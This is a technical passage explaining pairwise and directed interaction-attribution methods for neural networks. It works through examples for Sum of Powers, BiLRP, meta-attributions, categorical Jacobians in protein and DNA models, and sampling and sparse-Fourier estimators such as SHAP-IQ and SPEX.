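In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) trace the leak to this rule for dividing products and propose another. They start by treating the Möbius coefficient of a set of inputs as a function of the input values. In the example, the coefficient is $x_1$ for input 1, zero for input 2 and $x_1x_2^2$ for the pair. A function smooth enough to equal its Taylor series is a sum of products of powers. They prove that if a method is linear, and its scores for ever better Taylor approximations approach its scores for the function itself, then how it divides each such product determines the method.

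Their method, Sum of Powers, gives a product that involves one or two inputs entirely to that input or pair. It divides a product of more inputs among pairs only, in proportion to the sum of each pair's exponents. If $t$ inputs take part and input $i$ has exponent $m_i$, the pair $(i,j)$ gets the share

$$\frac{1}{t-1}\cdot\frac{m_i+m_j}{\sum_k m_k}$$

In the two-input example, this gives the single scores 1 and 0 and a pair score of 9. The methods also differ for a three-way product such as $x_1x_2^2x_3$:

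| Share of $x_1x_2^2x_3$ | Integrated Hessians (both entries) | Sum of Powers | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair (1,2) | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| Pair (1,3) | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Pair (2,3) | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| Single inputs together | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |

Like Shapley-Taylor, Sum of Powers keeps interaction effects out of single-feature scores, but it gives more credit to inputs with higher exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think this is fairer, and call splitting $x_1^{100}x_2$ equally between its two inputs unsophisticated. Their argument is reasonable for quantities such as a dose or a temperature, which can take intermediate values. It is weaker for words, because the exponent only describes how the network responds to vectors partway between a word and its stand-in.

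Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also describe a repaired version of integrated Hessians, which scores single inputs and pairs by their Möbius coefficients and uses the original rule only for larger sets. In that version, some three-way effects still contribute to the scores for single inputs. They doubt that one best method exists and recommend choosing a method according to its purpose.

Baniecki and colleagues give a formula for Sum of Powers that doesn't require a Taylor series. It measures how much the integrated-gradients score of $i$ changes when $j$ is added to the context, averages this change over contexts, and adds the same quantity with $i$ and $j$ swapped. In the example, the score of input 1 rises by 3 (from 1 to 4) and that of input 2 by 6 (from 0 to 6), for a total of 9. The next section treats these two parts as directed scores. The formula contains no second derivatives, so it also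 works for ReLU networks without smoothing. However, the number of contexts again doubles with each additional input.

### The multilinear extension

Derivatives also lead back to the Shapley interaction index, through a function that Owen introduced in 1972. The multilinear extension of a value function $v$ is

$$\tilde v(z)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}v(S)\prod_{i\in S}z_i\prod_{i\notin S}(1-z_i)$$

Heidari and Rabusseau explain that the multilinear extension is the expected output when each input $i$ is kept with probability $z_i$, independently of the others. It equals $v(S)$ when every $z_i$ is 0 or 1, where $S$ is the set of inputs with $z_i = 1$, and it is linear in each $z_i$ when the others are held fixed.

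Its mixed second derivative with respect to $z_i$ and $z_j$ is the pair's expected mixed difference. With every probability set to $t$, averaging over $t$ gives the Shapley interaction index, as in the previous section:

$$I^{\mathrm{Sh}}_{ij}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial^2\tilde v}{\partial z_i\,\partial z_j}(t,\dots,t)\,dt$$

The three-input game from the previous section has the extension $z_1+2z_1z_2+3z_1z_2z_3$. Its derivative with respect to $z_1$ and $z_2$ is $2+3z_3$, so the integral is again 3.5.

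This integral resembles the one in integrated Hessians but uses a different function. For $x_1+x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 3), the multilinear extension is $z_1+9z_1z_2$. At the midpoint $z=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ it equals 2.75, the average of the four outputs 0, 1, 0 and 10, while the original function at its midpoint (0.5, 1.5) equals 1.625. For text, the extension averages the outputs for texts in which every word is either present or masked, while integrated Hessians gives the network half-strength words that no text contains. The extension's mixed derivative is 9 everywhere, so the Shapley interaction score is 9 and none of the interaction leaks out of the pair. Using the extension doesn't prevent leakage by itself, because applying integrated gradients twice to $z_1+9z_1z_2$ would still give the pair only 4.5.

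Along the line $(t,\dots,t)$, the mixed derivative is a polynomial of degree at most $n-2$, so its values at $n-1$ points determine the integral. Computing these values exactly requires the outputs for all $2^n$ subsets. Heidari and Rabusseau avoid this by training a compact multilinear model to approximate the network and computing both single and pair scores from that model.

### Models that compare two inputs

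Second derivatives are much easier to handle in models that measure similarity. Such a model turns two inputs $a$ and $b$, perhaps two images or an image and a caption, into vectors known as embeddings, and multiplies these entry by entry:

$$y(a,b)=\sum_{m=1}^h\varphi_m(a)\,\psi_m(b)$$

A user will want to know which part of $a$ matches which part of $b$. The mixed derivative for such a pair is

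$$\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial a_i\,\partial b_j}=\sum_{m=1}^h\frac{\partial\varphi_m}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial\psi_m}{\partial b_j}$$

When a model's output $y$ is the dot product of two encoders' outputs, the mixed derivative $\partial^2 y/\partial a_i\,\partial b_j$, where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are features of the two inputs, contains only first derivatives of the encoders, so it does not vanish in ReLU networks. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) multiplies this derivative by $a_ib_j$ to get a simple pair score. If the encoders are ReLU networks without constant terms, these scores add up to $y$.

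Gradients become noisy in deep networks, which makes these scores noisy too, so Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP, which replaces the gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique passes the value of one embedding entry back through the network. At each layer, it divides the value assigned to each neuron $k$ among the neurons $j$ below it in proportion to $a_j\,(w_{jk}+\gamma\max(0,w_{jk}))$, where $a_j$ is the activation of $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is the connecting weight. A positive $\gamma$ favours connections that raise the output, and $\gamma=0$ gives the gradient version. BiLRP does this for all $h$ entries of both embeddings, multiplies the two results for each entry, and adds up the products. This takes $2h$ backward passes, however many pairs of input features there are.

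Eberle and colleagues tested the method on a task with known answers by training a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences. The gradient version found the matches fairly well but added some spurious negative scores. BiLRP with $\gamma=0.09$ reduced these considerably and came closest to the true matches. The best $\gamma$ was small but not zero, and finding it is easy only when the true matches are known.

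BiLRP also showed that networks can rate images as similar for the wrong reasons. One image model rated two video frames of a footballer taking a corner kick as similar partly because of the motionless corner flag. When researchers wanted to match astronomical tables in books from the 15th to 17th centuries, a general-purpose image network relied partly on the table borders, while a network built for the task matched the digits. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) extends BiLRP to transformers, using propagation rules designed for them. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) applies BiLRP to image representations and merges pixel pairs into pairs of patches, because there are too many pixel pairs to display.

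A related method, integrated Jacobians, averages the first derivatives of each encoder along a path from a baseline, as the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) explains. With baselines $a'$ and $b'$, the pair score is

$$(a_i-a_i')(b_j-b_j')\sum_{m=1}^h\int_0^1\frac{\partial\varphi_m\bigl(a'+\alpha(a-a')\bigr)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha\int_0^1\frac{\partial\psi_m\bigl(b'+\beta(b-b')\bigr)}{\partial b_j}\,d\beta$$

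The two paths are independent, so together they cover a whole rectangle, and the pair scores include the entire interaction. They add up to $y(a,b)-y(a',b)-y(a,b')+y(a',b')$, the mixed difference of the two complete inputs. If one encoder returns $x_1$ and the other $x_2^2$, the score at (1, 3) is $1\cdot3\cdot1\cdot3=9$, compared with the 4 that integrated Hessians assigns to the pair.

Moeller and colleagues (2025) apply second-order attributions of this kind to CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Their scores link parts of the caption to regions of the image. Scores of this type cover only pairs with one feature from each input, so if "not" changes the meaning of "red" within a caption, that effect has no score of its own and is mixed into each word's scores with the image regions.

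### The cost for language models

Janizek and colleagues needed fewer than 300 points along the path for all of their problems, and often about 50. They timed several methods on 1,000 inputs to a small five-layer network. With 500 features per input, sampling the Shapley interaction index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours, even with only 200 samples. Integrated Hessians scaled much better, although, according to their preprint, it was slower than existing methods when there were few features.

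In a language model, each token is a vector, so the score of two tokens is a sum over all pairs of their coordinates. Software can multiply the Hessian by a chosen vector without storing the matrix, and one such product gives the scores of one token with all others at one point of the path. A text of 500 tokens and a path of 50 points require 25,000 products. Removing words from the full context took 125,251 model runs for the same text, but each run needs less computation and memory than a Hessian product.

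*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hessian on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but it produces a single score per token. It multiplies a measure of how much flows through attention from the token to the predicted word by a weighted sum of two terms. One is the change in the model's predictions when the token is masked. The other is the curvature of the predicted word's log probability, calculated from the token's own block of the Hessian in the main text and from the token's whole row in the appendix.

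Neither kind of curvature identifies a pair. For $x_1+x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 3), the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&6\\6&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries, 0 and 2, omit the mixed derivative of 6. The row sums, 6 and 8, include it, but with more than two inputs, a row sum doesn't show which other input an interaction involves. Both versions also use absolute values, which removes the sign. HETA takes derivatives only at the actual input, so it can miss interactions if the output is flat around that point.

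Even for single scores, the full Hessian is out of reach. With 512 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, it would have more than four trillion entries. Pramanik and colleagues estimate the curvature from products with random vectors, and they tested cheaper versions on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Faithfulness here measures how strongly the prediction suffers when the highest-scoring tokens are removed:

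| Curvature term | Seconds per 1,000 texts of 512 tokens | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 455 | 0.61 |
| Low-rank approximation | 330 | 0.59 |
| Six layers only | 305 | 0.57 |
| Squared gradients instead of the Hessian | 240 | 0.52 |

The absolute times are hard to reconcile with the method as described, which masks every token in turn. One run of GPT-J over 512 tokens takes about 6 trillion operations, or some 20 milliseconds at the top speed of the A100 chip they used. Masking 512 tokens would therefore take about ten seconds per text, but the reported time is 0.455 seconds. The comparison between versions is probably more useful than the absolute times.

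For texts of 2,048 tokens, the full calculation took 1,230 seconds. Combining the low-rank approximation with overlapping windows of 512 tokens reduced this to 580 seconds and lowered faithfulness from 0.58 to 0.55. These shortcuts may work less well for pair scores. Pramanik and colleagues tested them only on single-token scores, and the windows would miss any interaction between tokens more than 512 positions apart, because such tokens never share a window.

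## Scores with a direction

The mixed difference for "not good" is −4 whichever word is taken first, so it can't show whether "not" modifies "good" or the other way round. Integrated Hessians and the indices that average mixed differences are also symmetric. Researchers have proposed directed scores for two purposes. Some measure how much one input changes the importance of another for a single output. Others are for models that predict something at every position, such as the amino acid at each place in a protein, and measure how much a change at one position changes the prediction at another.

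### Explaining an attribution score

Baniecki and colleagues build directed scores on top of an existing first-order attribution, such as the Shapley value or integrated gradients. They call the results meta-attributions, because these explain an explanation. To find out what determines the score of input $i$, the analyst does the following:

1. Keep input $i$ in place throughout.
2. For each subset $S$ of the other inputs, keep $S$, replace the rest with stand-ins, and compute the attribution score of $i$ for the altered input, $\phi_i(S\cup\{i\})$.
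3. Treat this score as if it were the model's output, and compute the Shapley value of every other input $j$.

As a formula, the influence of $j$ on the score of $i$ is

$$\varphi_{j\to i}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[\phi_i(S\cup\{i,j\})-\phi_i(S\cup\{i\})\bigr]$$

The weights are those of the Shapley interaction index, but the bracket contains two attribution scores instead of four outputs. The individual effect of $i$ is its score with all other inputs removed, $\phi_i(\{i\})$. The sum of this effect and the influences of all other inputs on $i$ equals the original score of $i$, a property Baniecki and colleagues call hierarchical efficiency.

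Directed scores depend on the attribution method, as the function $x_1+x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 3) shows. With integrated gradients, the directed scores are the two changes calculated in the previous section. Input 2 contributes 3 to the attribution of input 1, and input 1 contributes 6 to the attribution of input 2. With Shapley values, the attribution of input 1 rises from 1 to 5.5 and that of input 2 from 0 to 4.5, so both directed scores are 4.5.

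Either way, the two directions add up to 9, the mixed difference. Baniecki and colleagues prove that, for any model, the two directions add up to the Shapley-Taylor score if the attribution inside is the Shapley value, and to the Sum of Powers score if it is integrated gradients. The individual effects also match those of the two indices.

When the directions are computed with Shapley values, each is always half of the Shapley-Taylor score, because the Shapley value divides every joint effect equally among the inputs involved. Integrated gradients can give the two directions different scores, but the split of 3 to 6 arises because it divides a product in proportion to the exponents. In the smooth "not good" function, both words have an exponent of 1. "Not" lowers the score of "good" from +3 to +1, and "good" lowers the score of "not" from −1 to −3, so both directions are −2 and the method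 doesn't identify "not" as the modifier.

Keeping input $i$ in place also prevents the leak that affects integrated Hessians. In 2001 the game theorists Hausken and Mohr proposed a measure of one player's value to another, which Baniecki and colleagues show amounts to applying the Shapley value twice. The second application removes input $i$ as well as the others, so part of the interaction is counted in the individual effects. In the example, each direction gets 2.25, and the remaining 4.5 goes to the individual effects.

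### Asymmetric and bivariate Shapley scores

Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, start from the model's output instead of an attribution. Their score for the influence of $j$ on $i$ is the difference between what $i$ adds to a context that includes $j$ and what $i$ adds to the same context without $j$, averaged over random orders of the features in which $j$ comes before $i$.

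That difference is the mixed difference, which is the same for both words. The weights depend only on the size of the context, so the exact score for two single words is the same in both directions. One of the paper's two formulas gives values twice as large as the other. The score in effect reverses Shapley-Taylor's weighting of contexts. For a pair among 20 inputs, it puts 10% of its weight on the full context and 0.5% on the empty one.

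Lu and colleagues nevertheless report different values for the two directions. In "you might not buy the ideas", which a BERT model classified as negative, "might" influenced "not" more than "not" influenced "might". Their formula cannot produce such a gap, so it must come from something else, such as sampling error (they estimated each score from 500 samples) or code that departs from the formula. Lu used the same kind of score in 2025 to analyse a classifier's mistakes.

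To test the scores, they used PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the nodes of a network by their incoming links, to turn them into a ranking of single words. They replaced the top fifth of the words in short film reviews with random words. The probability of the predicted class fell by 0.19 on average for BERT and by 0.43 for RoBERTa, a related model. With five other interaction methods, it fell by at most 0.11 for BERT and 0.13 for RoBERTa. When padding tokens replaced the words instead, the drop for RoBERTa was only 0.17. The test shows that the rankings find important words, but it provides little evidence about the direction of the scores.

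Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, ask how important input $i$ is when $j$ is present. Their bivariate Shapley value sets the output to zero for every subset that lacks $j$ and then computes the ordinary Shapley value of $i$:

$$E_{j\to i}=\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\\ j\in S}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

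This differs from a mixed difference because it never subtracts the effect that $i$ has without $j$. The two models from the first section illustrate this:

| | Model with negation | Model that only adds |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "good" given "not" | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Score of "not" given "good" | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Gap between the two | 2 | 2 |

When "not" is present, adding "good" changes the output by −1 in the first model and +1 in the second, and "good" comes after "not" in half of all orders. The adding model has nonzero scores in both directions although it contains no interaction. The difference between the two directions is also the same in both models. For any number of inputs, this difference is half of a weighted average of $v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})$. Neither term includes both inputs, so the difference reflects which of the two has the larger effect without the other.

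The score is more useful for finding redundancy. Masoomi and colleagues explained why a recurrent network, an older design that reads text word by word, classified "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful" as negative. "Worst", "awful" and "surprisingly" had the largest Shapley values. "Worst" and "awful" each had no influence once the other was present, so the two are interchangeable. "Surprisingly" also lost its influence when "worst" was present, but not vice versa. A mixed difference can't express this one-sided redundancy. A directional score of zero means that one input makes another redundant, whereas a mixed difference of zero means that the two act independently in that context.

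The next table gives all of these scores for $x_1+x_1x_2^2$ at (1, 3), where the output is 10. It also includes gradient × input, an attribution that multiplies each input by the output's derivative with respect to that input.

| Method | Input 1 alone | Input 2 alone | Influence of 2 on 1 | Influence of 1 on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-attribution, integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Meta-attribution, Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
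| Meta-attribution, gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Shapley value applied twice | 3.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Shapley interaction | – | – | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Bivariate Shapley | 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

A meta-attribution has the same faults as the attribution it explains. The scores based on gradient × input add up to 28 because gradient × input itself doesn't add up to the output.

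### Token pairs in Gemma 3

Meta-attributions have the advantage of working with attribution methods designed for transformers. Baniecki and colleagues used AttnLRP, which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to attention layers. One backward pass scores all input tokens, so each altered input can be used for every target token $i$. For fewer than 20 inputs, they computed the Shapley values exactly. For language-model prompts, they sampled subsets, with a limit of 32 for each token other than the target, or 928 for a prompt of 30 tokens.

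The first test of the method used a transformer with 760 parameters that adds and subtracts whole numbers. In an input that subtracts −5, the minus sign raised the AttnLRP score of "−5" by 5.38, while "−5" lowered the score of the minus sign by 1.95. The two directions can therefore have opposite signs. These signs describe how AttnLRP distributes credit, whereas the mixed difference for the same pair has only one sign.

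The main language experiment used eight versions of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Four had been trained to follow instructions, and the other four had only their initial training. The researchers wrote 21 prompts and marked two to four pairs of interacting tokens in each, such as "not bad", "false positive" and "honey butter". Each model answered in up to 100 tokens, and the researchers averaged the scores over the answer.

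One prompt asked whether a recipe with honey butter was suitable for a vegan guest. By itself, AttnLRP ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, and the directed scores added a strong link between "honey" and "butter". In a radiology report that found no pulmonary embolism, "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", but "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". Some strong pairs were pieces of one word, such as "class" and "ify". Pairs of repeated words, such as two occurrences of "patient", sometimes had negative scores, which Baniecki and colleagues interpreted as redundancy.

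The paper summarises its results with recall, the share of marked pairs that rank among the top K% of all directed scores, for K up to 15. It compares the meta-attributions with AttnLRP alone and plots both as curves without giving the values. It finds no significant differences between model sizes. Models without instruction training gave different results, which the paper attributes to those models misunderstanding some prompts.

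The comparison isn't quite even. For AttnLRP alone, a pair's score is the absolute value of the sum of its two token scores, so a pair with +5 and −5 gets zero. Baniecki and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, because a first-order method misses such pairs. For meta-attributions, they used the larger of the pair's two directed scores in absolute value. If they ranked this maximum against all the individual directed scores, as the paper describes, random and independent scores would place about 28% of pairs in the top 15%, compared with 15% if each pair had a single score. Taking the maximum also discards the direction, so the experiment doesn't test whether the directions are right.

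Baniecki and colleagues describe the analysis as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts, and say a rigorous comparison would need faithfulness tests, such as inserting and deleting pairs of tokens. Their theory also assumes a fixed stand-in for removed inputs. A later section covers their more quantitative results for image-text models.

### Influence between positions in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in 20 types. Protein language models learn to predict masked residues, and they output 20 logits at every position, one per type. Residues that touch in the folded protein often change together in evolution, because a change in one makes a matching change in the other more likely to survive. If replacing one residue strongly affects the model's prediction for another, the two may be in contact.

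Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, turned this idea into a score, the categorical Jacobian. An ordinary Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The categorical version replaces whole residues instead of taking derivatives. For a protein $x$, it records

$$J_{i,a,j,b}=f_{j,b}(x_{i\to a})-f_{j,b}(x)$$

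where $x_{i\to a}$ is the protein with amino acid $a$ at position $i$, and $f_{j,b}$ is the logit for amino acid $b$ at position $j$. Each run shows the effect on every position at once, so the calculation needs 19 runs per residue and one for the original protein. A protein with 300 residues takes 5,701 runs.

The result is a 20 × 20 table for each ordered pair of positions. To predict contacts, Zhang and colleagues subtract the averages from these tables and make the whole array symmetric, which removes the direction. They then turn each table into a single number, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

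$$m_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_{a}\sum_{b}J_{i,a,j,b}^2}$$

Some positions have high scores with every other position. To correct for this, they subtract the score that the row and column totals alone would predict:

$$c_{ij}=m_{ij}-\frac{\bigl(\sum_k m_{kj}\bigr)\bigl(\sum_k m_{ik}\bigr)}{\sum_{k,l}m_{kl}}$$

They applied this to the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, a protein language model, using 1,431 proteins with known structures. For a protein of length $L$, they took the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs that were more than 24 residues apart. On average, 80% of these were real contacts, compared with 67% for a standard statistical model that they fitted to related sequences of each protein. They had to replace whole residues because small changes to the numbers that encode a residue barely affected ESM-2's output.

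Zhang and colleagues also studied how much surrounding sequence the model needs to predict a contact. Using a faster contact predictor, they masked everything except two short segments that touch each other, then revealed neighbouring residues step by step. In the protein SusD, the predicted contact was absent with 13 neighbours revealed on each side and fully present with 14. For segments whose centres were 15 residues apart, 82% of the contacts that reappeared did so mostly in one such jump. Revealing neighbours worked about three times as well as revealing random residues. They conclude that ESM-2 stores pairs of short motifs that tend to occur together, rather than working out the physics of folding. The jumps also show how much an influence score can depend on its context.

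### Dependencies in DNA and RNA

Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, applied the same approach to models that predict the letters of DNA or RNA. There are only four letters, or nucleotides, so each position needs three replacements. The score of position $i$ for position $j$ is the largest change in the odds of any letter at $j$:

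$$e_{ij}=\max_{a,b}\left|\log_2\frac{\mathrm{odds}(n_j=b\mid n_i=a)}{\mathrm{odds}(n_j=b\mid n_i\text{ unchanged})}\right|$$

The other letters, including the one at $j$, stay the same. In a yeast transfer RNA, a small folded molecule that helps build proteins, position 1 pairs with position 72. The letters at these positions in the DNA are T and A. When the researchers changed the T at position 1 to an A, the predicted odds of a T at position 72 rose about 200-fold. The model had learned which letters pair without any training on RNA structures.

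Maps of these scores showed several kinds of biological structure. Solid blocks along the diagonal often marked short sequences that regulatory proteins bind. In yeast, a score based on these blocks separated binding sites from other DNA almost as well as a method built from binding experiments (0.82 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance). Positions at the start of an intron, a stretch that cells cut out of RNA, depended strongly on those at its end. In *E. coli*, the maps suggested four previously unreported RNA structures, and chemical experiments supported them. For RNA contacts outside the standard pairing rules, the scores reached 0.79, compared with 0.64 for a predictor trained on known structures.

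Each pair of positions has two scores, one for each direction. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues used the larger score to predict contacts in 172 yeast transfer RNAs, and the predictions were almost perfect. The signal was weaker when they used derivatives or masking instead of replacement.

A model's design can also create patterns in these maps. Maps from models that read DNA in groups of six letters show artificial 6 × 6 blocks along the diagonal. Evo, a model that generates DNA from left to right, can't use later letters to predict earlier ones, so all of its influences point forward. The researchers therefore also ran it on the opposite strand. In any left-to-right model, including language models that write text this way, a forward influence is no evidence that the earlier input controls the later one. The maps also showed that models trained only on the human genome had learned almost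 nothing about the structure of human transfer RNAs, while models trained on many species had learned at least part of it.

### PISA

Some networks predict an experimental measurement at every position of a DNA sequence, such as how often a protein binds there. Analysts usually add up the predictions over a region and score each letter's contribution to the total. This hides which positions each letter affects. In *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026) instead score each letter separately for every output position, a method they call pairwise influence by sequence attribution (PISA).

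The scores come from DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values. According to the documentation for BPReveal, the software that includes PISA, the outputs are logits, so a score is the logarithm of a factor by which a letter raises or lowers the signal. The published *Peer Review File* (2026) records a reviewer's objection that PISA is just DeepSHAP without the usual adding up, and the authors' reply that the algorithm is trivial but the idea and its biological use are new.

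Keeping the positions separate revealed new patterns. Across hundreds of sites, the binding sequence of the proteins Oct4 and Sox2 had broad effects, while Nanog's had local ones. PISA also helped with MNase-seq, an experiment that locates nucleosomes, the spools that DNA winds around. The enzyme used in the experiment cuts some sequences more readily than others, which distorts the data. McAnany and colleagues used the scores to separate this bias from the real signal, then trained better models of nucleosome positions. Computing the scores for the whole yeast genome took a few days on three A100 chips, but 1,500 regions were enough to train the bias model. The researchers also designed a DNA sequence to shift nucleosomes and confirmed the effect in yeast, though at only one site.

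### Why influence scores are not mixed differences

A mixed difference compares four values of one output as two inputs change. The categorical Jacobian and the nucleotide dependency score change one input and measure the output at another position, without changing both positions together. PISA also links an input to an output position rather than linking two inputs.

An influence score can therefore be high without an interaction. If the logit at position 3 is $x_1+x_2$, both inputs influence position 3, but their mixed difference is zero. If the logit is $x_1x_2$ instead, the mixed difference is 1 when both inputs are 1 and their baselines are 0, but the influence between positions 1 and 2 is zero if neither affects the prediction at the other.

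For proteins, one could also score a pair of residues by changing both at once and subtracting the effects of the single changes. A protein with 300 residues has about 16 million possible double changes, compared with 5,700 single ones. Zhang and colleagues consider double changes too computationally demanding for language models and find that single changes are enough to reveal contacts.

Single changes can work because they sometimes contain the same information. Take two DNA positions where the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to each of the pairs TA and AT and 0.1 to each of AA and TT. If the first letter changes from T to A, the odds of T against A at the second position rise from 1/4 to 4, so their natural logarithm rises by 2.77. The mixed difference in the log probability of the whole sequence, with TA as the starting point, is

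$$\log0.4-\log0.1-\log0.1+\log0.4=2.77$$

The influence between two positions is the same in both directions whenever all of a model's predictions come from one consistent probability distribution over whole sequences. The simpler statistical models of protein families have this property, and Zhang and colleagues note that the categorical Jacobian recovers these models' pairwise terms exactly.

Masked language models don't guarantee such consistency. If the log odds of two specific letters respond differently in the two directions, the model's predictions are inconsistent with each other, and the difference doesn't show which position controls the other. Nucleotide dependency scores can differ between directions even in a consistent model, because they compare one letter with the other three combined and keep only the largest change.

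## Estimating pair scores for long inputs

An index that averages over contexts depends on the model's output for every subset of the inputs. Twenty inputs have 190 pairs and 1,048,576 subsets, and it is still feasible to run a small, fast model on all of them. A thousand inputs have 499,500 pairs, and the number of subsets has 302 digits. Estimates for long texts therefore use only a tiny share of the subsets. Most methods that need few model runs make assumptions about the outputs they don't compute.

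Researchers test an estimator's accuracy on inputs whose exact scores they can calculate. Thies and colleagues compute a relative error by adding up the squared errors of all pair scores and dividing by the sum of the squared exact scores. In the three-input game from the section on averaging, the exact Shapley interaction scores are 3.5, 1.5 and 1.5. Estimates of 3, 2 and 1 would have a relative error of 0.75/16.75, or about 0.045. An estimator that returned zero for every pair would have a relative error of 1.

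### Sampling

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley interaction index, which treats a pair as a single item in a random order. The analyst shuffles all inputs and computes a mixed difference for each pair of neighbours in the shuffled order, with the inputs before them as the context. With 20 inputs, one order takes 40 model runs and covers 19 of the 190 pairs. With 1,000 inputs, getting an average of one mixed difference per pair takes about a million runs.

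For a few chosen pairs, however, sampling is practical even on long inputs, because each context takes four runs whether the text has 20 words or 1,000. If a pair's mixed difference has a standard deviation of 1 across contexts, averaging over 100 random contexts estimates its mean with a standard error of 0.1.

SHAP-IQ uses every run for every pair. For a given pair, each output $v(T)$ occurs in exactly one mixed difference. Its sign is positive if $T$ contains both inputs or neither, and negative if it contains one. A pair score is therefore a weighted sum of all outputs, which a random sample of $m$ subsets can estimate:

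$$\hat I_{ij}=\frac1m\sum_{T\text{ sampled}}\pm\,\frac{w(T\setminus\{i,j\})}{P(T)}\,v(T)$$

Here $w$ is the index's weight for the context, and $P(T)$ is the probability of drawing $T$. For Banzhaf scores, the fraction is always 4 when all subsets are equally likely to be drawn.

The drawback is that the estimates are noisy even when there are no interactions. If the output is 10 for every subset, each draw still contributes +40 or −40, and the standard error after 10,000 draws is 0.4. Subtracting a typical output first removes this constant part, but the effects of single inputs add noise in the same way. Thies and colleagues prove that the variance for Shapley pair scores can grow in proportion to the number of inputs when all subset sizes are equally likely. For single Shapley values, it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

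SVARM-IQ reduces the noise by grouping the sampled subsets by size and by which members of the pair they contain. It averages the outputs within each group, then combines the averages. In the example with a constant output, every group averages 10, so the terms cancel exactly.

### Regression

KernelSHAP-IQ fits a formula to the sampled outputs. As in the regression behind Faith-Shap, the formula contains a score for each input and each pair, and the weights of the sampled subsets depend on the index. If the model has no interactions among three or more inputs, such a regression can recover all pair scores exactly from enough suitable runs, whereas SHAP-IQ's estimates would still be noisy.

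The number of unknowns limits this approach. Including a constant, there are 211 for 20 inputs, 5,051 for 100 and 500,501 for 1,000. Without a further assumption, the analyst needs at least as many runs as unknowns. The amount of computation for ordinary least squares also grows with the square of the number of unknowns.

A penalty on nonzero coefficients lets the regression work with fewer runs if most coefficients are close to zero. But the analyst still has to list every candidate interaction, and 100 inputs have about 79 million interactions of up to five inputs.

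### SPEX: finding a few interactions without listing them all

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, also assume that only a few interactions matter, but their method finds these without going through a list. It describes the model with Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients. The Fourier coefficient of a set $T$ is

$$F(T)=\frac1{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S)$$

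so outputs count positively if an even number of the set's members are in place and negatively if an odd number are. For "not good", with outputs of 0, 3, −1 and −2, the coefficients are 0 for the empty set, −0.5 for "good", 1.5 for "not" and −1 for the pair. The Banzhaf score of a pair is four times its Fourier coefficient, here −4. The Shapley interaction score also needs the coefficients of larger sets with an even number of members:

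$$I^{\mathrm{Sh}}_{ij}=4\sum_{\substack{R\supseteq\{i,j\}\\|R|\text{ even}}}\frac{F(R)}{|R|-1}$$

Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to noise than Möbius coefficients. A Möbius coefficient of five inputs adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so their errors accumulate, whereas a Fourier coefficient is an average, in which errors tend to cancel.

To see how the search works, take seven words and a model with a single nonzero coefficient, $F=2$ for words 3 and 6. The output is +2 if both or neither of these words are in place, and −2 if only one is. The analyst doesn't know which words matter and starts with all seven masked, which gives +2. Restoring a group of words flips the sign only if the group contains an odd number of the words that matter:

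| Words restored | Output | Number of relevant words in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | −2 | odd |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | +2 | even |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | −2 | odd |

Among sets of one or two words, only {5}, {1, 4}, {2, 7} and {3, 6} fit this pattern, and we can separate them by testing more groups. With six well-chosen groups, we can identify any set of up to three of the seven words. That is only one test fewer than testing each word separately, but for 1,000 words, 55 groups are enough to identify any set of up to five.

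The groups come from BCH codes, which are error-correcting codes used in digital communication. A receiver uses similar odd-or-even checks to find the few bits that a noisy channel has flipped, and fast algorithms exist for this. SPEX treats the relevant words as the flipped bits. A code that can handle five errors can therefore find a set of three words even if two signs are wrong.

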